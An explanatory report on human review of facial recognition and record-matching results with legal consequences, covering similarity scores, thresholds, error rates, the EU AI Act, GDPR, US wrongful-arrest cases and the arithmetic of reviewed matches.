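# Human review as a safeguard for automated identification with legal consequences

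## How automated identification works and where people come in

Automated identification is the use of software to propose or confirm who a person is from a face, a fingerprint or a written record. Police forces use it to identify people in security camera footage, border agencies to compare travellers with their passports, and benefit offices and banks to check that claimants and customers are who they say they are. The result can lead to an arrest, a refusal of entry, a stopped payment or a closed account, so laws and official policies commonly require a person to check the software's match before anyone acts on it. This safeguard is called human review, or "a human in the loop", and its value depends a good deal on who does the checking and what that person can see.

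### Verification and search

The software does one of two jobs. In verification, it compares one person with one record to test that person's claim about who they are. At a passport gate, for example, it compares a traveller's face with the photograph in the passport to check that the passport is theirs. In an identification search, it compares a picture of an unknown person (the probe image) with a database of known people (the gallery), in the hope of finding a match. *Recital 17* of the EU AI Act excludes verification from "remote biometric identification" on the ground that verification is likely to have a minor impact on people's rights by comparison.

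Both jobs use the same operation, described in *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. A detector finds the face in the image and usually crops and resizes it. A feature extractor, now a neural network trained on many labelled photographs, turns the face into a template, a list of numbers that should be similar for two pictures of the same person and different for pictures of different people. A comparator then measures how far apart two templates are and produces a single similarity score. To search a gallery, most systems repeat the comparison for every template in it and sort the results.

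The extractor's input image is small, often 112 by 112 pixels and seldom more than 256 by 256. At that size skin pores and individual hairs disappear, and the software typically doesn't use fine marks such as moles and scars. A person with the original photographs can compare these marks. If a scar is plain on one face and absent from the other, that may be enough to show that the photographs are of different people, even identical twins. This is a good technical reason for human review, but only when both photographs are sharp enough to show the scar.

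### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A similarity score is not the probability that two images show the same person, so a reviewer who reads 0.98 as "98 per cent certain" has misunderstood it. Each developer uses its own scale. The National Academies mention scales that run from 0 to 1, 0 to 19,000 and 0.6 to 0.9. Slides by Grother, who tests these systems at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), list two strong matches from two companies' software, one scored 6803.72 and the other 0.4118. Low scores are also ambiguous, because a blurred photograph of the right person can score as low as a clear photograph of a stranger.

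The system's owner sets a threshold, and the software reports a match whenever a score is above it. The software can then make a false match, linking two different people, or a false non-match, failing to link two images of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but adds false non-matches, and lowering it does the reverse. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), a British test for the Home Office, illustrates this trade-off. At a threshold of 2010, 5 per cent of searches for people who were not in the gallery still returned a match. At 7727, 5 per cent of searches for people who were in the gallery failed to find them. Neither error occurred within a range of thresholds between the two on those good-quality photographs, but the laboratory warns that scores shift with image quality, so an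 owner may have to adjust the threshold for each use.

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* that a search needs a higher threshold than a verification to give the same protection against false matches. A search makes many more comparisons. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly reports as matches, and owners of door-entry systems typically aim for about 1 in 10,000. At that setting, an impostor at the door gets one comparison, while a search of a gallery of a million strangers would produce about a hundred false matches.

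Police searches usually do not use a threshold. The software returns a candidate list, which ranks the most similar faces in the gallery and whose length is normally set by the system's owner. Investigators want a list because the right person may not rank near the top. The National Academies describe a test in which NIST searched a heavily blurred photograph against 12 million others. One algorithm ranked the right person 16th and another ranked him 42nd. A strict threshold would probably have discarded both leads. However, the list comes back full even when the person is not in the gallery, in which case every name on it is wrong. The reviewer also has to pick a match from the list, whereas with a threshold the reviewer checks a match the software has already made.

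### Matching records instead of faces

Much automated identification involves no image. An agency that wants to know whether a claimant also appears in another agency's records compares written fields such as name, date of birth and identity number. The software scores how well two records agree and reports a link if the score is above a cut-off. It may allow for a misspelling or a swapped day and month. As with image matching, a stricter rule makes fewer false links, such as between two men who share a name and a birthday, but misses more true ones, such as when a woman has changed her surname.

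Reviewing a record match is in one respect harder than reviewing a face match, because two entries that agree on name and birth date look the same whether they belong to one person or two. Only further information, such as an address history or a telephone call, can tell them apart. According to *A Risk Assessment Framework for Digital Identification Systems* (Woodruff, Drewry and colleagues, 2025), biometrics came into official use mainly to tie paperwork to a physical person. Many systems now combine biometrics with record matching.

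### Who each error harms

A false match can harm either of the two people involved. In a police search, it casts suspicion on someone who merely resembles the suspect. In a check for duplicate benefit claims, it can delay an honest application or cause it to be rejected. At a locked door, it lets an impostor in, which harms whoever owns what is inside.

A false non-match involves one person and, unless that person would rather not be recognised, denies them access they are entitled to. Often this is trivial, as when a phone fails to unlock and its owner types a code. It is more serious when the person has no other way to prove who they are. The National Academies give the example of a time clock that repeatedly fails to recognise an employee, who then appears absent from work. According to press reports cited by Woodruff and colleagues, people in some refugee camps scan their irises to receive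 food and cash. A failed scan there could leave a family without rations unless someone on site can override it.

Human review covers false matches and false non-matches unevenly. At an automated passport gate, an officer steps in after the gate has rejected someone, so the officer can correct a false non-match but doesn't see an impostor the gate lets through. In a police search, a human reviews every candidate list, and the risk is instead that the reviewer may accept the wrong face.

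Both harms come from mistakes about who someone is. In an error of entitlement, the agency identifies the right person but has the wrong figure for her income or applies the wrong rule to her case. Somebody has to check the sums and the rules to catch these errors, because comparing faces or birth dates more carefully will not reveal them.

### From image to legal effect

People do three jobs between the software's output and its legal effect, and "human in the loop" may mean any of them. The reviewer compares the faces or records and accepts or rejects the match. The investigator treats an accepted match as a lead and checks whether the named person was connected to the event. The official decides whether to make the arrest, sign the warrant, refuse entry or stop the payment. A single officer may do more than one of these jobs. In British police searches after the event, more than one officer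 typically judges the candidate matches, according to the National Physical Laboratory. When an officer photographs someone in the street and searches from a mobile device, that same officer judges the result.

The Superior Court of New Jersey (2023) described an example of this sequence in *State v. Arteaga*. After an armed robbery at a store in West New York, detectives found footage from a nearby property of a man walking around for about ten minutes. They sent a still from it to a state intelligence centre, where an investigator found no match and offered to try again with a better image. The detectives instead sent all the raw footage to the New York City Police Department (NYPD), where a detective made a new still, searched it against the department's own databases and named Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match".

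The first person involved is whoever chooses the picture. That person can see the whole film, and the choice of frame affects everything after it. In Arteaga's case, both the still and the gallery changed between the failed search and the successful one, so it is unclear which change made the difference. A result of "no match" also does not necessarily end the search. The Legal Aid Society (2025), which defends people who cannot afford a lawyer, alleges that an intelligence unit within the NYPD has run searches after the section responsible for them found nothing.

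The NYPD describes how its searches should go in *Facial Recognition Technology*, a procedure issued in March 2020, a few months after the Arteaga search, and in *Facial Recognition* (2026). The detective on the case submits images with a case number. A specialist reviewer, whom the department calls a facial recognition investigator, confirms that the search has a permitted purpose. The reviewer then chooses the probe image from those submitted, or returns them if their quality is too poor. The reviewer may crop or rotate the image and correct its brightness, but may not alter the face.

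Next the reviewer runs the search against a gallery of arrest and parole photographs. The search returns a pool of candidates, but the reviewer can't tell from it whether the right person is in the gallery. As the National Academies observe of police galleries generally, someone with no photograph on file cannot appear, whether guilty or innocent. The reviewer compares each candidate with the probe image feature by feature (eyes, ears, hairline, scars, tattoos) and can reject every one of them. If the reviewer keeps one, it goes to other reviewers and then to a supervisor, who can approve it, order more work or report a negative result. This process is fairly thorough on paper, but many organisations do less, according to Edakoth and colleagues, who note that reviewers often have no formal training in comparing faces or no time for a full comparison.

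Under the NYPD's 2020 procedure, the reviewer also ran a background check on the candidate before passing the name on for peer review. The 2026 policy gives that check to the detective who asked for the search. Separating the roles this way looks sensible, because a reviewer who knows that a candidate has a robbery record may find it harder to judge the faces alone. However, the newer policy still counts a background investigation as part of the complete "facial recognition analysis".

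The investigator then receives a "possible match report". The department says this contains the probe image and a notice that the match alone does not establish probable cause, the American legal standard for an arrest. Its description does not mention the score, the candidate's rank or the faces that the reviewer rejected. Under the 2020 procedure, the search results go into the case file, so an investigator who looks there may learn more. The investigator cannot officially redo the comparison but decides what happens next. The match is supposed to be only an investigative lead, not proof of identity.

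Independent evidence matters most at this point. It links the person to the event and would exist even if the software had never named them, such as a fingerprint on the till or phone records that put the person in the store. In West New York, detectives made photo arrays, each with Arteaga's picture among five fillers, and two store employees picked him out. One of them had not been in the store during the robbery, according to Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024). Even an identification by a witness who was there is weaker evidence than it seems, because the software had selected Arteaga for his resemblance to the face on film, and an innocent man selected that way is more likely than most to look right to a witness. The NYPD states that it has never arrested anyone solely on facial recognition results, but that could be true even if the only other evidence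 for an arrest were an array of this kind.

The official reviews the case last, usually with the least information. A judge who reads a warrant application sees the investigator's account of the evidence and may learn little about the automated search unless the investigator describes it. The judge can refuse the warrant or ask for more information. The National Academies raise, but do not answer, the question of whether a match alone could justify a stop or an arrest under the US Constitution. The NYPD rules this out as a matter of policy.

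After that, the person has to object, and someone accused on the strength of a search can contest only what they know about. Arteaga asked for details of how the NYPD had found him, and the trial court refused most of the request. In June 2023 the appeal court reversed that decision and held that he was entitled to detailed information, even though an out-of-state agency had run the search, according to EPIC's *NJ Court Says Defendant Entitled to Detailed Discovery* (2023). Prosecutors have since opposed disclosure in the case of another defendant, Tybear Miles, and taken the issue to the state's supreme court, according to Biometric Update's *Fight over disclosure of FRT used by NJ cops*. The State of New Jersey's *Appellant's brief in support of motion* argues that the search is irrelevant because an informant's tip would have led officers to the same witnesses anyway. If so, the evidence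 against Miles is independent of the search, and the quality of the search hardly matters. But a defendant who cannot find out how the search went will struggle to show that the evidence depended on it.

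## What the law asks of human reviewers

European and American law both put a person between an automated match and its consequences. The EU regulates the software, the organisation that uses it and the decision that follows. The United States has no general federal statute on police face searches, so it relies mostly on the constitutional limits on arrest. Neither sets a share of false matches that a reviewer must catch, so the legal texts show what agencies must arrange but not how often reviewers are right.

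### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, which Annex III lists by use. Point 1(a) covers remote biometric identification, which typically takes place at a distance and without the person's active involvement. It excludes systems whose sole purpose is verification, so the duties attached to point 1(a) do not apply to passport gates, selfie checks at banks or face unlock on phones. The reason given in recital 17 is that verification has only a minor impact. That reasoning fits phones better than banks, where a customer can lose her account because the software cannot match her to her own passport. A separate entry in Annex III covers identification by migration and border agencies, again with an exception for checking travel documents.

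A company that supplies a high-risk system must design it so that people can effectively oversee it, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026. Article 14(4) lists what the supplier must enable an overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies;
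- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and give too little weight to evidence against it;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

Under the law, someone reviewing a face search would presumably need to know the limits of similarity scores and candidate lists, and have the power to reject every candidate. But the supplier's duties are to make good oversight possible, and it could meet some of them by doing very little. For example, an on-screen warning may well be enough to keep an officer "aware" of automation bias, even if it changes no decisions.

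Article 26(2) requires the organisation using the system, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*). Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources for this. Neither provision sets a minimum length of training, a minimum time for each comparison or a test that reviewers must pass.

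Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is the Act's most specific requirement for reviewers. "Separately" could mean that each person compares the images without knowing the other's answer, or merely that each presses a button. Recital 73, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight* reproduces beside the article, leans towards the weaker reading. Under the recital, the two people may include the system's operator, the rule should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and automatic log entries may be enough to prove that both confirmed the match. How much a second reviewer helps depends largely on whether the two tend to make the same mistakes.

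EU or national law can exempt systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum from the two-person rule if it considers the rule disproportionate. This exception covers the agencies whose mistakes can lead to detention or refused entry. A shop or stadium that may lawfully run such a system gets no equivalent exception. Legislators justified the rule by citing the serious consequences of an incorrect match, so it is odd that they let governments waive it where those consequences are usually worst.

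Police may use live face recognition in public places only for listed purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in certain serious crimes. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand. Article 5(3), whose text is in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, also bars any decision with an adverse legal effect on a person "based solely on the output" of the live system.

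Article 26(10) applies the same bar to searches after the event. It also requires police to seek authorisation within 48 hours when they use such a system to look for a particular suspect or convicted person. They do not need authorisation when first identifying a potential suspect from objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. A search like the one that named Francisco Arteaga, which began with footage of an unknown man, would probably be exempt from authorisation, but the bar on relying solely on the result would still apply.

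The Act does not define "solely". On a lenient reading, an officer complies by looking at the two photographs and agreeing with the software. On a stricter reading, the officer needs independent evidence that connects the person with the crime. The stricter reading makes better sense of the text as a whole, because Article 14(5) already deals with human confirmation of the match, and a further prohibition would add little if the same confirmation satisfied it. This argument is not conclusive, because even on the lenient reading the prohibition would add something where national law has waived Article 14(5).

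### When the duties apply

Only one of these provisions, Article 5(3), applies today. The Act's prohibitions took effect in February 2025, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists them among the rules that already apply. The other provisions were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. That law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

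The new date for systems listed in Annex III is 2 December 2027, as the Slovenian regulator confirms in AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Those sections contain Articles 14 and 26, so the requirements on the overseer's abilities, the two-person rule, the duty to assign competent staff and the bar on relying solely on a search after the event do not apply until then. According to a Council of the European Union document on the original proposal, no system legally counts as high-risk until section 1 applies, so the duties written for high-risk systems cover no system before then.

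Public agencies, including police forces, that keep their present software may have several more years before Article 14 binds them. As adopted in 2024, the Act generally exempted high-risk systems already on the market until someone significantly changed their design, but required those intended for public authorities to comply by August 2030. *AI Act update*, from Luxembourg's industry federation FEDIL, still lists 2 August 2030 as the final deadline for certain high-risk systems that public authorities use.

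### Data protection law and "solely automated" decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right applies equally to verification, search and record matching, so the customer locked out of her bank account may have a claim under the GDPR even though the AI Act's two-person rule does not protect her.

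Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If the decision is based on biometric data used to identify someone, the only exceptions are explicit consent and a law that serves a substantial public interest.

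An organisation can also avoid Article 22 by involving a person in the decision. The *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018), issued by Europe's data protection authorities, then known collectively as the Article 29 Working Party, advise that this involvement must be more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Under the guidelines, an employee who routinely applies the machine's answer does not count as human involvement.

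The leading judgment is *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a German credit agency's scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after the agency assessed her negatively. The agency argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that the law would otherwise have a gap when two organisations split the work, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would not be answerable for the refusal.

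The same reasoning could apply to automated identification. If a benefit office almost always stops a payment when another organisation's software reports a duplicate identity, the report may be the real decision, even if an official signs the letter. This would extend the ruling, though. The credit score predicted someone's future behaviour, and a court might treat a statement about who someone is differently.

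The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more closely at the reviewers in a 2023 case on Uber's closure of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its software only flagged the suspicion and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account. A lower court had accepted this as human involvement, but the appeal court described the human part as not much more than symbolic because Uber had not shown enough about what its employees actually did. The case matters for the AI Act's two-person rule because it suggests that two people's agreement proves little without evidence of how they reached it.

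Police work falls under a separate EU law, the Law Enforcement Directive. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. Because this is a directive, each country's own legislation sets the details.

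The Court of Justice has come closest to describing a proper review of police matches in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case on the EU scheme for checking airline passengers' data against databases and risk criteria. The scheme requires a person to review each match individually. The Court held that member states must set clear and precise rules for this review, with objective criteria for the staff who carry it out, and that its result must take precedence over the automated one. The Court also noted that in 2018 and 2019 reviewers had rejected the matches for at least five out of every six people the automated checks had flagged. This suggests that reviewers can reject matches in large numbers, at least when the matches are poor and the reviewers have other information to check. The figure does not measure how many wrong matches they let through.

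Britain rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In applying this test, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which is the automated assessment of someone's characteristics or behaviour. The Act gives little other guidance on what makes involvement meaningful, but ministers may make regulations to define it. The Act also relaxes the old restriction by allowing organisations to take most solely automated decisions, provided they inform the person and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Tighter conditions remain for decisions based on sensitive data, including biometric data used for identification.

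British police can also act on an automated decision first and withhold the usual safeguards when, for example, telling the person affected would obstruct an investigation. A human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. Later review may work for a decision that is easy to undo, but an arrest is hard to undo.

English judges have also doubted that a human check is a sufficient answer to faulty software. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal considered whether the force had done enough to find out if its live facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The force argued that officers reviewed each match before anyone acted on it. The court held that this review did not discharge the force's duty to check for bias. It observed that people also make mistakes and are known to be unreliable at identification, which is why judges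 warn juries about eyewitnesses. The force lost on this point even though no one had proved that the software was biased.

### The limits on arrest in the United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires police to have probable cause for an arrest, meaning enough trustworthy information for a reasonable officer to believe that the person committed a crime. The rule long predates face recognition and does not mention reviewers, but it affects what officers must do with a match. The National Academies left open whether a match alone could justify an arrest. In November 2026 a federal trial judge in Kentucky answered that question in *Osorio v. Kilmer*.

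*Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, in the Argentine legal newspaper Diario Judicial, gives a full account of the judge's opinion. The case began in August 2024, when a man calling himself Ernesto Ramirez tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The teller thought his Texas driving licence was fake and refused, and the man left. Security cameras had filmed his unobstructed face. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still through face recognition software, which linked it to a police mugshot and to a picture on a Facebook profile under another name. For reasons not on record, Kilmer concluded that the profile belonged to the man in the mugshot, Alain Vizcay Osorio.

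The men in the images before the court were both Black and had facial hair, but otherwise looked little alike. Osorio's head shape, haircut, features and complexion were different. Yet the detective wrote in his criminal complaint that he had found the mugshot using "investigative tools" and compared it with the video, and that the subjects matched. He did not mention face recognition. A court issued an arrest warrant based on the complaint.

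Police arrested Osorio, a Nebraska resident, in Florida in January 2025. He was extradited to Kentucky and spent 15 days in custody before his release on bail. A grand jury indicted him in March. Prosecutors dropped the case in May, after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska when the man presented the cheque. Under the Florence police department's own policy, face recognition was a source of leads and could not establish probable cause without further investigation.

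Osorio sued the detective for unlawful arrest and malicious prosecution. A valid warrant normally defeats a claim of unlawful arrest, unless the officer obtained it with knowingly or recklessly false or misleading statements that were necessary for probable cause. Judge S. Chad Meredith applied that test to the complaint, in which only the "investigative tools" and the claimed match connected Osorio with the bank. The rest described the crime but not who had committed it. Kilmer relied on an earlier ruling that an officer's failure to verify information does not in itself make an arrest unlawful. Meredith distinguished that case because the information had come from an FBI file and nobody had alleged that the officer misled the court.

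The detective also claimed qualified immunity, which protects American officials from paying damages unless they violated a "clearly established" right. He noted that Osorio had cited no case barring police from basing probable cause on face recognition alone. Judge Meredith found the necessary principles in older rulings against relying on untrustworthy evidence and against using recklessly false statements to obtain arrests. He added that the conduct would be obviously illegal even without those rulings. He imagined a detective who consults a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy, about each passer-by and then tells a court that he used "investigative tools". Meredith conceded that face recognition is probably more reliable than the toy, but he saw little difference in principle between trusting one without question and trusting the other.

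This ruling refused to end the suit at an early stage, when the judge had to assume that Osorio's allegations were true. It did not find the detective liable. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that Kilmer denies wrongdoing. He could still obtain immunity, depending on further evidence. The ruling is a trial court's decision, so it does not bind other courts.

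The reasoning still matters for human review, because the detective had stated that he compared the photograph with the video and saw the same man. On the alleged facts, the judge concluded that the detective had exercised no independent judgement and had left the question of probable cause entirely to the software. His comparison was not enough to justify the arrest, because it was visibly poor and nothing else pointed to Osorio. The opinion doesn't settle what would happen with a close lookalike, whom a careful officer might honestly accept as the same man.

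The other half of the ruling concerns candour, because a judge can hardly question a face search that the officer has described only as "investigative tools". The ACLU of Ohio objects to the same kind of omission in *State v. Tolbert*, a Cleveland murder case. According to its *ACLU Ohio files amicus brief raising concerns about use facial recognition technology*, police concealed their reliance on a face search when they applied for a search warrant. When an officer arrests someone without a warrant, as may happen after a street scan with the US immigration agencies' face-matching app, no judge sees the evidence beforehand.

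Departmental policies are often more specific than the Constitution, but breaking one does not necessarily give the arrested person a claim. Under the Kentucky League of Cities' template policy for the state's police forces (2025), a breach can lead only to internal discipline or criminal charges. Florence's policy mattered in Osorio's suit because it put the detective on notice that he could not rely on the software alone. Some departments have no such policy. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* reports that Fargo, North Dakota, acknowledged that it had neither a written policy nor in-house training on face recognition. The city was answering a suit by Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman who spent six months in custody after a false match. It denies breaking the law and maintains that its detective also used other methods. Detroit's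 police accepted tighter rules in a 2024 court settlement, which binds only that city.

### The case against relying on human oversight

The strongest general criticism of these laws comes from Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies from around the world. Some prohibit or restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Others require that officials be free to depart from the algorithm. A third group requires "meaningful" human involvement, which usually means that officials must understand the algorithm and have the authority to override it.

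Green argues that all of these assume people can oversee algorithms, and that the evidence doesn't support this. In the research he reviews, people both defer to algorithms and override them when they shouldn't, and they struggle to judge how good a particular output is. Explanations and training have not reliably solved the problem. Green also argues that an oversight rule makes a faulty algorithm easier to adopt, because an agency can answer any doubt about its accuracy by pointing to the official who has the final say. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that official. On this view, a safeguard that doesn't work may be worse than none, since without it the agency would have had to defend the software.

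His remedy is to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works, rather than leaving individual reviewers to make it work case by case. The public or its representatives would then review this justification and could refuse approval.

Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. This limits how far his findings apply to identification, because someone who is poor at second-guessing a forecast may still be good at seeing that two photographs show different people. His remedy suits identification unusually well, because an agency can give reviewers pairs of photographs whose true identities it knows and count their mistakes, whereas a forecast about a defendant in jail may have no outcome to compare it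 with. There seems to be little reason to exempt an agency that relies on reviewers to prevent wrongful arrests from running such a test first. Testing would delay systems that might turn out to be useful, and small departments might need someone else to do it.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price take a different line in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). These American law professors argue that legislators often require a human without deciding what the human is for. They describe nine possible roles:

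| Role | What the person is there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors and bias, or adapt a general rule to an unusual case |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision |
| Dignitary | Ensure that people are not treated merely as data |
| Accountability | Bear liability or blame |
| Stand-in | Represent human values, or show that someone did something |
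| Friction | Slow the process down |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job |
| Interface | Help affected people deal with the system |

The roles need different people and different working conditions, and they can conflict. An official who has to give reasons to an upset claimant needs time and a good manner, while someone who compares faces all day needs perceptual skill and may be better off never meeting the claimant. Crootof and her co-authors warn that adding a human to a machine can combine the weaknesses of both as easily as their strengths. They want lawmakers to say which role the human is meant to fill, and then to regulate the whole arrangement so that the human can fill it.

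The European provisions on human review serve different purposes, though their terms are similar. Article 14(4) of the AI Act mostly describes correction and resilience, including a stop button. The GDPR's right to human intervention, along with the rights to state one's view and contest the result, has more to do with reasons and dignity. An agency could fully comply with these GDPR rights and still be poor at catching false matches.

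Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction mathematically in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*. They borrow the concept of an oracle, an outside source that a program can query, from computability theory, the study of what machines can calculate in principle. They treat the human as the oracle and distinguish arrangements by the queries the program can make.

In the simplest arrangement, called trivial monitoring, the program computes an answer for every input without needing the human, which corresponds to a total function. In the next, the program turns each case into one question, and the human's reply becomes the final output. This corresponds to a many-one reduction, in which a program decides whether *x* is in a set *A* by computing *f(x)* and asking whether *f(x)* is in another set *B*, where *x* is in *A* exactly when *f(x)* is in *B*. The most involved arrangement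 corresponds to a Turing reduction, in which the program can ask many questions, choose later ones based on earlier replies, and continue computing afterwards.

A reviewer who sees one pair of faces and clicks "same" or "different" is in the middle position. The reviewer's answer decides the outcome, but the software has chosen *f(x)*, which is everything on the screen, including the candidate and the crop. Even a careful reviewer cannot use a better photograph from a file they never see. A reviewer who can request another frame of the film, look at other candidates and rerun the search has a more interactive role. The formalism describes only what information can pass between person and machine, not whether a particular reviewer will use it well.

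Chiodo and colleagues use the distinction to criticise British and EU law, which in their view favours certain arrangements without regard to whether they achieve its aims. They also list ways these arrangements fail, many of which are beyond the human's control. A law that holds the human responsible for those failures makes that person a scapegoat. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had earlier called this position the "moral crumple zone" (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

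Whether blame is fair depends on what the person could have done. If Osorio's allegations are true, it is fair to blame the detective, because he had both images, was supposed to investigate further under department policy, and had the authority to do so. It would be much less fair to blame a contractor who had ten seconds to approve a pair of cropped faces and no way to ask for more.

### What a person can add besides accuracy

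Defenders of human review can reply that it is meant to ensure accountability as well as accuracy. Someone must answer for a decision to lock a person up or cut off their income, and courts cannot cross-examine a similarity score or order it to pay damages. Osorio could sue the detective because a named officer had signed the complaint. If the software had issued the warrant request, he might have faced a vendor and a police department blaming each other.

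A person can also hear the other side. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it ends someone's welfare payments, with a chance to appear in person and confront adverse evidence. This right has value even if the official is no better than a computer at matching records, because the claimant learns the case against them and can answer it. And a person can use discretion, which more accurate software would not replace. An officer may correctly identify a shoplifter and decide that a warning is enough, or a border official may let a stranded family through while a colleague sorts out their papers.

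The legal scholar Aziz Huq is sceptical of the more ambitious forms of this argument. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he contends that human decisions also have serious flaws, including hidden reasoning and bias, and that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision may serve people better. His argument is strongest for decisions that are mainly measurements. It therefore applies better to comparing two faces, which is close to measurement, than to deciding whether to arrest the person the comparison identifies.

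The reply therefore justifies having a human decide what to do with a match and hear any objection to it. It gives weaker support for having a reviewer who only compares the images, rarely meets the person concerned and has no say over what happens next. If that reviewer does not reduce errors, their signature in the log gives the accused no hearing and hardly anyone to hold to account. A hearing may also correct a mistaken identification, because the accused can present facts that a photograph doesn't show. Osorio's proof that he had been at work in Nebraska ended the prosecution four months after his arrest.

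## The arithmetic of a reviewed match

Where a law requires a person to confirm a match, a few rates determine how often confirmed matches are correct. The software and the reviewer are two tests in sequence. The software passes some true matches and some false ones to the reviewer, who accepts some of each. A false match leads to action only if it passes both tests.

### False matches per search

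A search of a gallery of *N* strangers produces *N* × *f* false matches on average, where *f* is the false match rate. At a rate of one in a million, a 10,000-person gallery produces a false match about once in a hundred searches, and a million-person gallery produces an average of one per search.

Some of those searches will produce no false matches and others two or three. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the chance of at least one false match as 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. Each stranger fails to match with probability 1 − *f*, and a search returns no false match only if all *N* strangers fail to match. When *N* × *f* is far below 1, the chance of at least one false match is approximately *N* × *f*. For a million people with *f* at one in a million, it is about 63 per cent, so roughly 370 of every 1,000 searches would return no false match and the other 630 would return about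 1,000 in total.

The formula assumes that the software compares the probe image with each gallery photograph separately. According to NIST, a significant minority of search algorithms do not, and some of those adjust their scores so that false matches do not increase with gallery size. The formula also does not apply to the "investigative" searches that NIST runs with the threshold at zero, which resemble police searches with a candidate list. These searches return a full list of fixed length whatever the false match rate, so the relevant rate is how often the reviewer picks someone from a list that does not contain the right person.

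A single false match rate can also hide differences between demographic groups. To account for them, NIST multiplies the number of people from each group in the gallery by the rate at which the software falsely matches that group with the group of the person in the probe image, then adds the results. Suppose a gallery holds 500,000 people from each of two groups, and the software never falsely matches people from different groups. Its false match rate is three in a million within the first group and one in a million within the second. A search then produces an average of 1.5 false matches for someone in the first group and 0.5 for someone in the second. Police galleries can widen such a gap because, as the National Academies point out, they may over-represent heavily policed groups and keep arrest photographs of people who were later acquitted.

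### A worked example

Suppose an agency runs 1,000 searches of a one-million-person gallery at a false match rate of one in a million. Suppose also that the wanted person is in the gallery in half of the searches, and that the software finds them in 95 per cent of those. The software would return 475 true matches (1,000 × 0.5 × 0.95) and about 1,000 false ones.

A reviewer now checks each match and accepts 67 per cent of the true ones and 20 per cent of the false ones. These rates are close to those that Edakoth and colleagues measured among untrained volunteers with clear photographs. A real reviewer would probably accept more than 20 per cent of the false matches, because the software in this example would return closer lookalikes than any the volunteers saw.

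| Checks on the match | True matches left | False matches left | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 475 | 1,000 | 68% |
| One reviewer | 318 | 200 | 39% |
| Two reviewers with independent errors | 213 | 40 | 16% |
| Two reviewers, the second repeating the first | 318 | 200 | 39% |

In general, let *p* be the share of searches in which the wanted person is in the gallery, *h* the share of those in which the software finds them, *a* the share of true matches the reviewer accepts and *b* the share of false matches the reviewer accepts. The share of confirmed matches that are right is then:

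*p* × *h* × *a* / (*p* × *h* × *a* + *N* × *f* × *b*)

Review multiplies the odds that a match is true by *a*/*b*. Before review, there are 475 true matches for every 1,000 false ones, or odds of 0.475 to 1. Here *a*/*b* is 0.67/0.20, or 3.35, so the odds rise to about 1.6 to 1 among the matches the reviewer accepts. A reviewer who accepted half of the true matches and half of the false ones would reject half of all matches without changing the odds.

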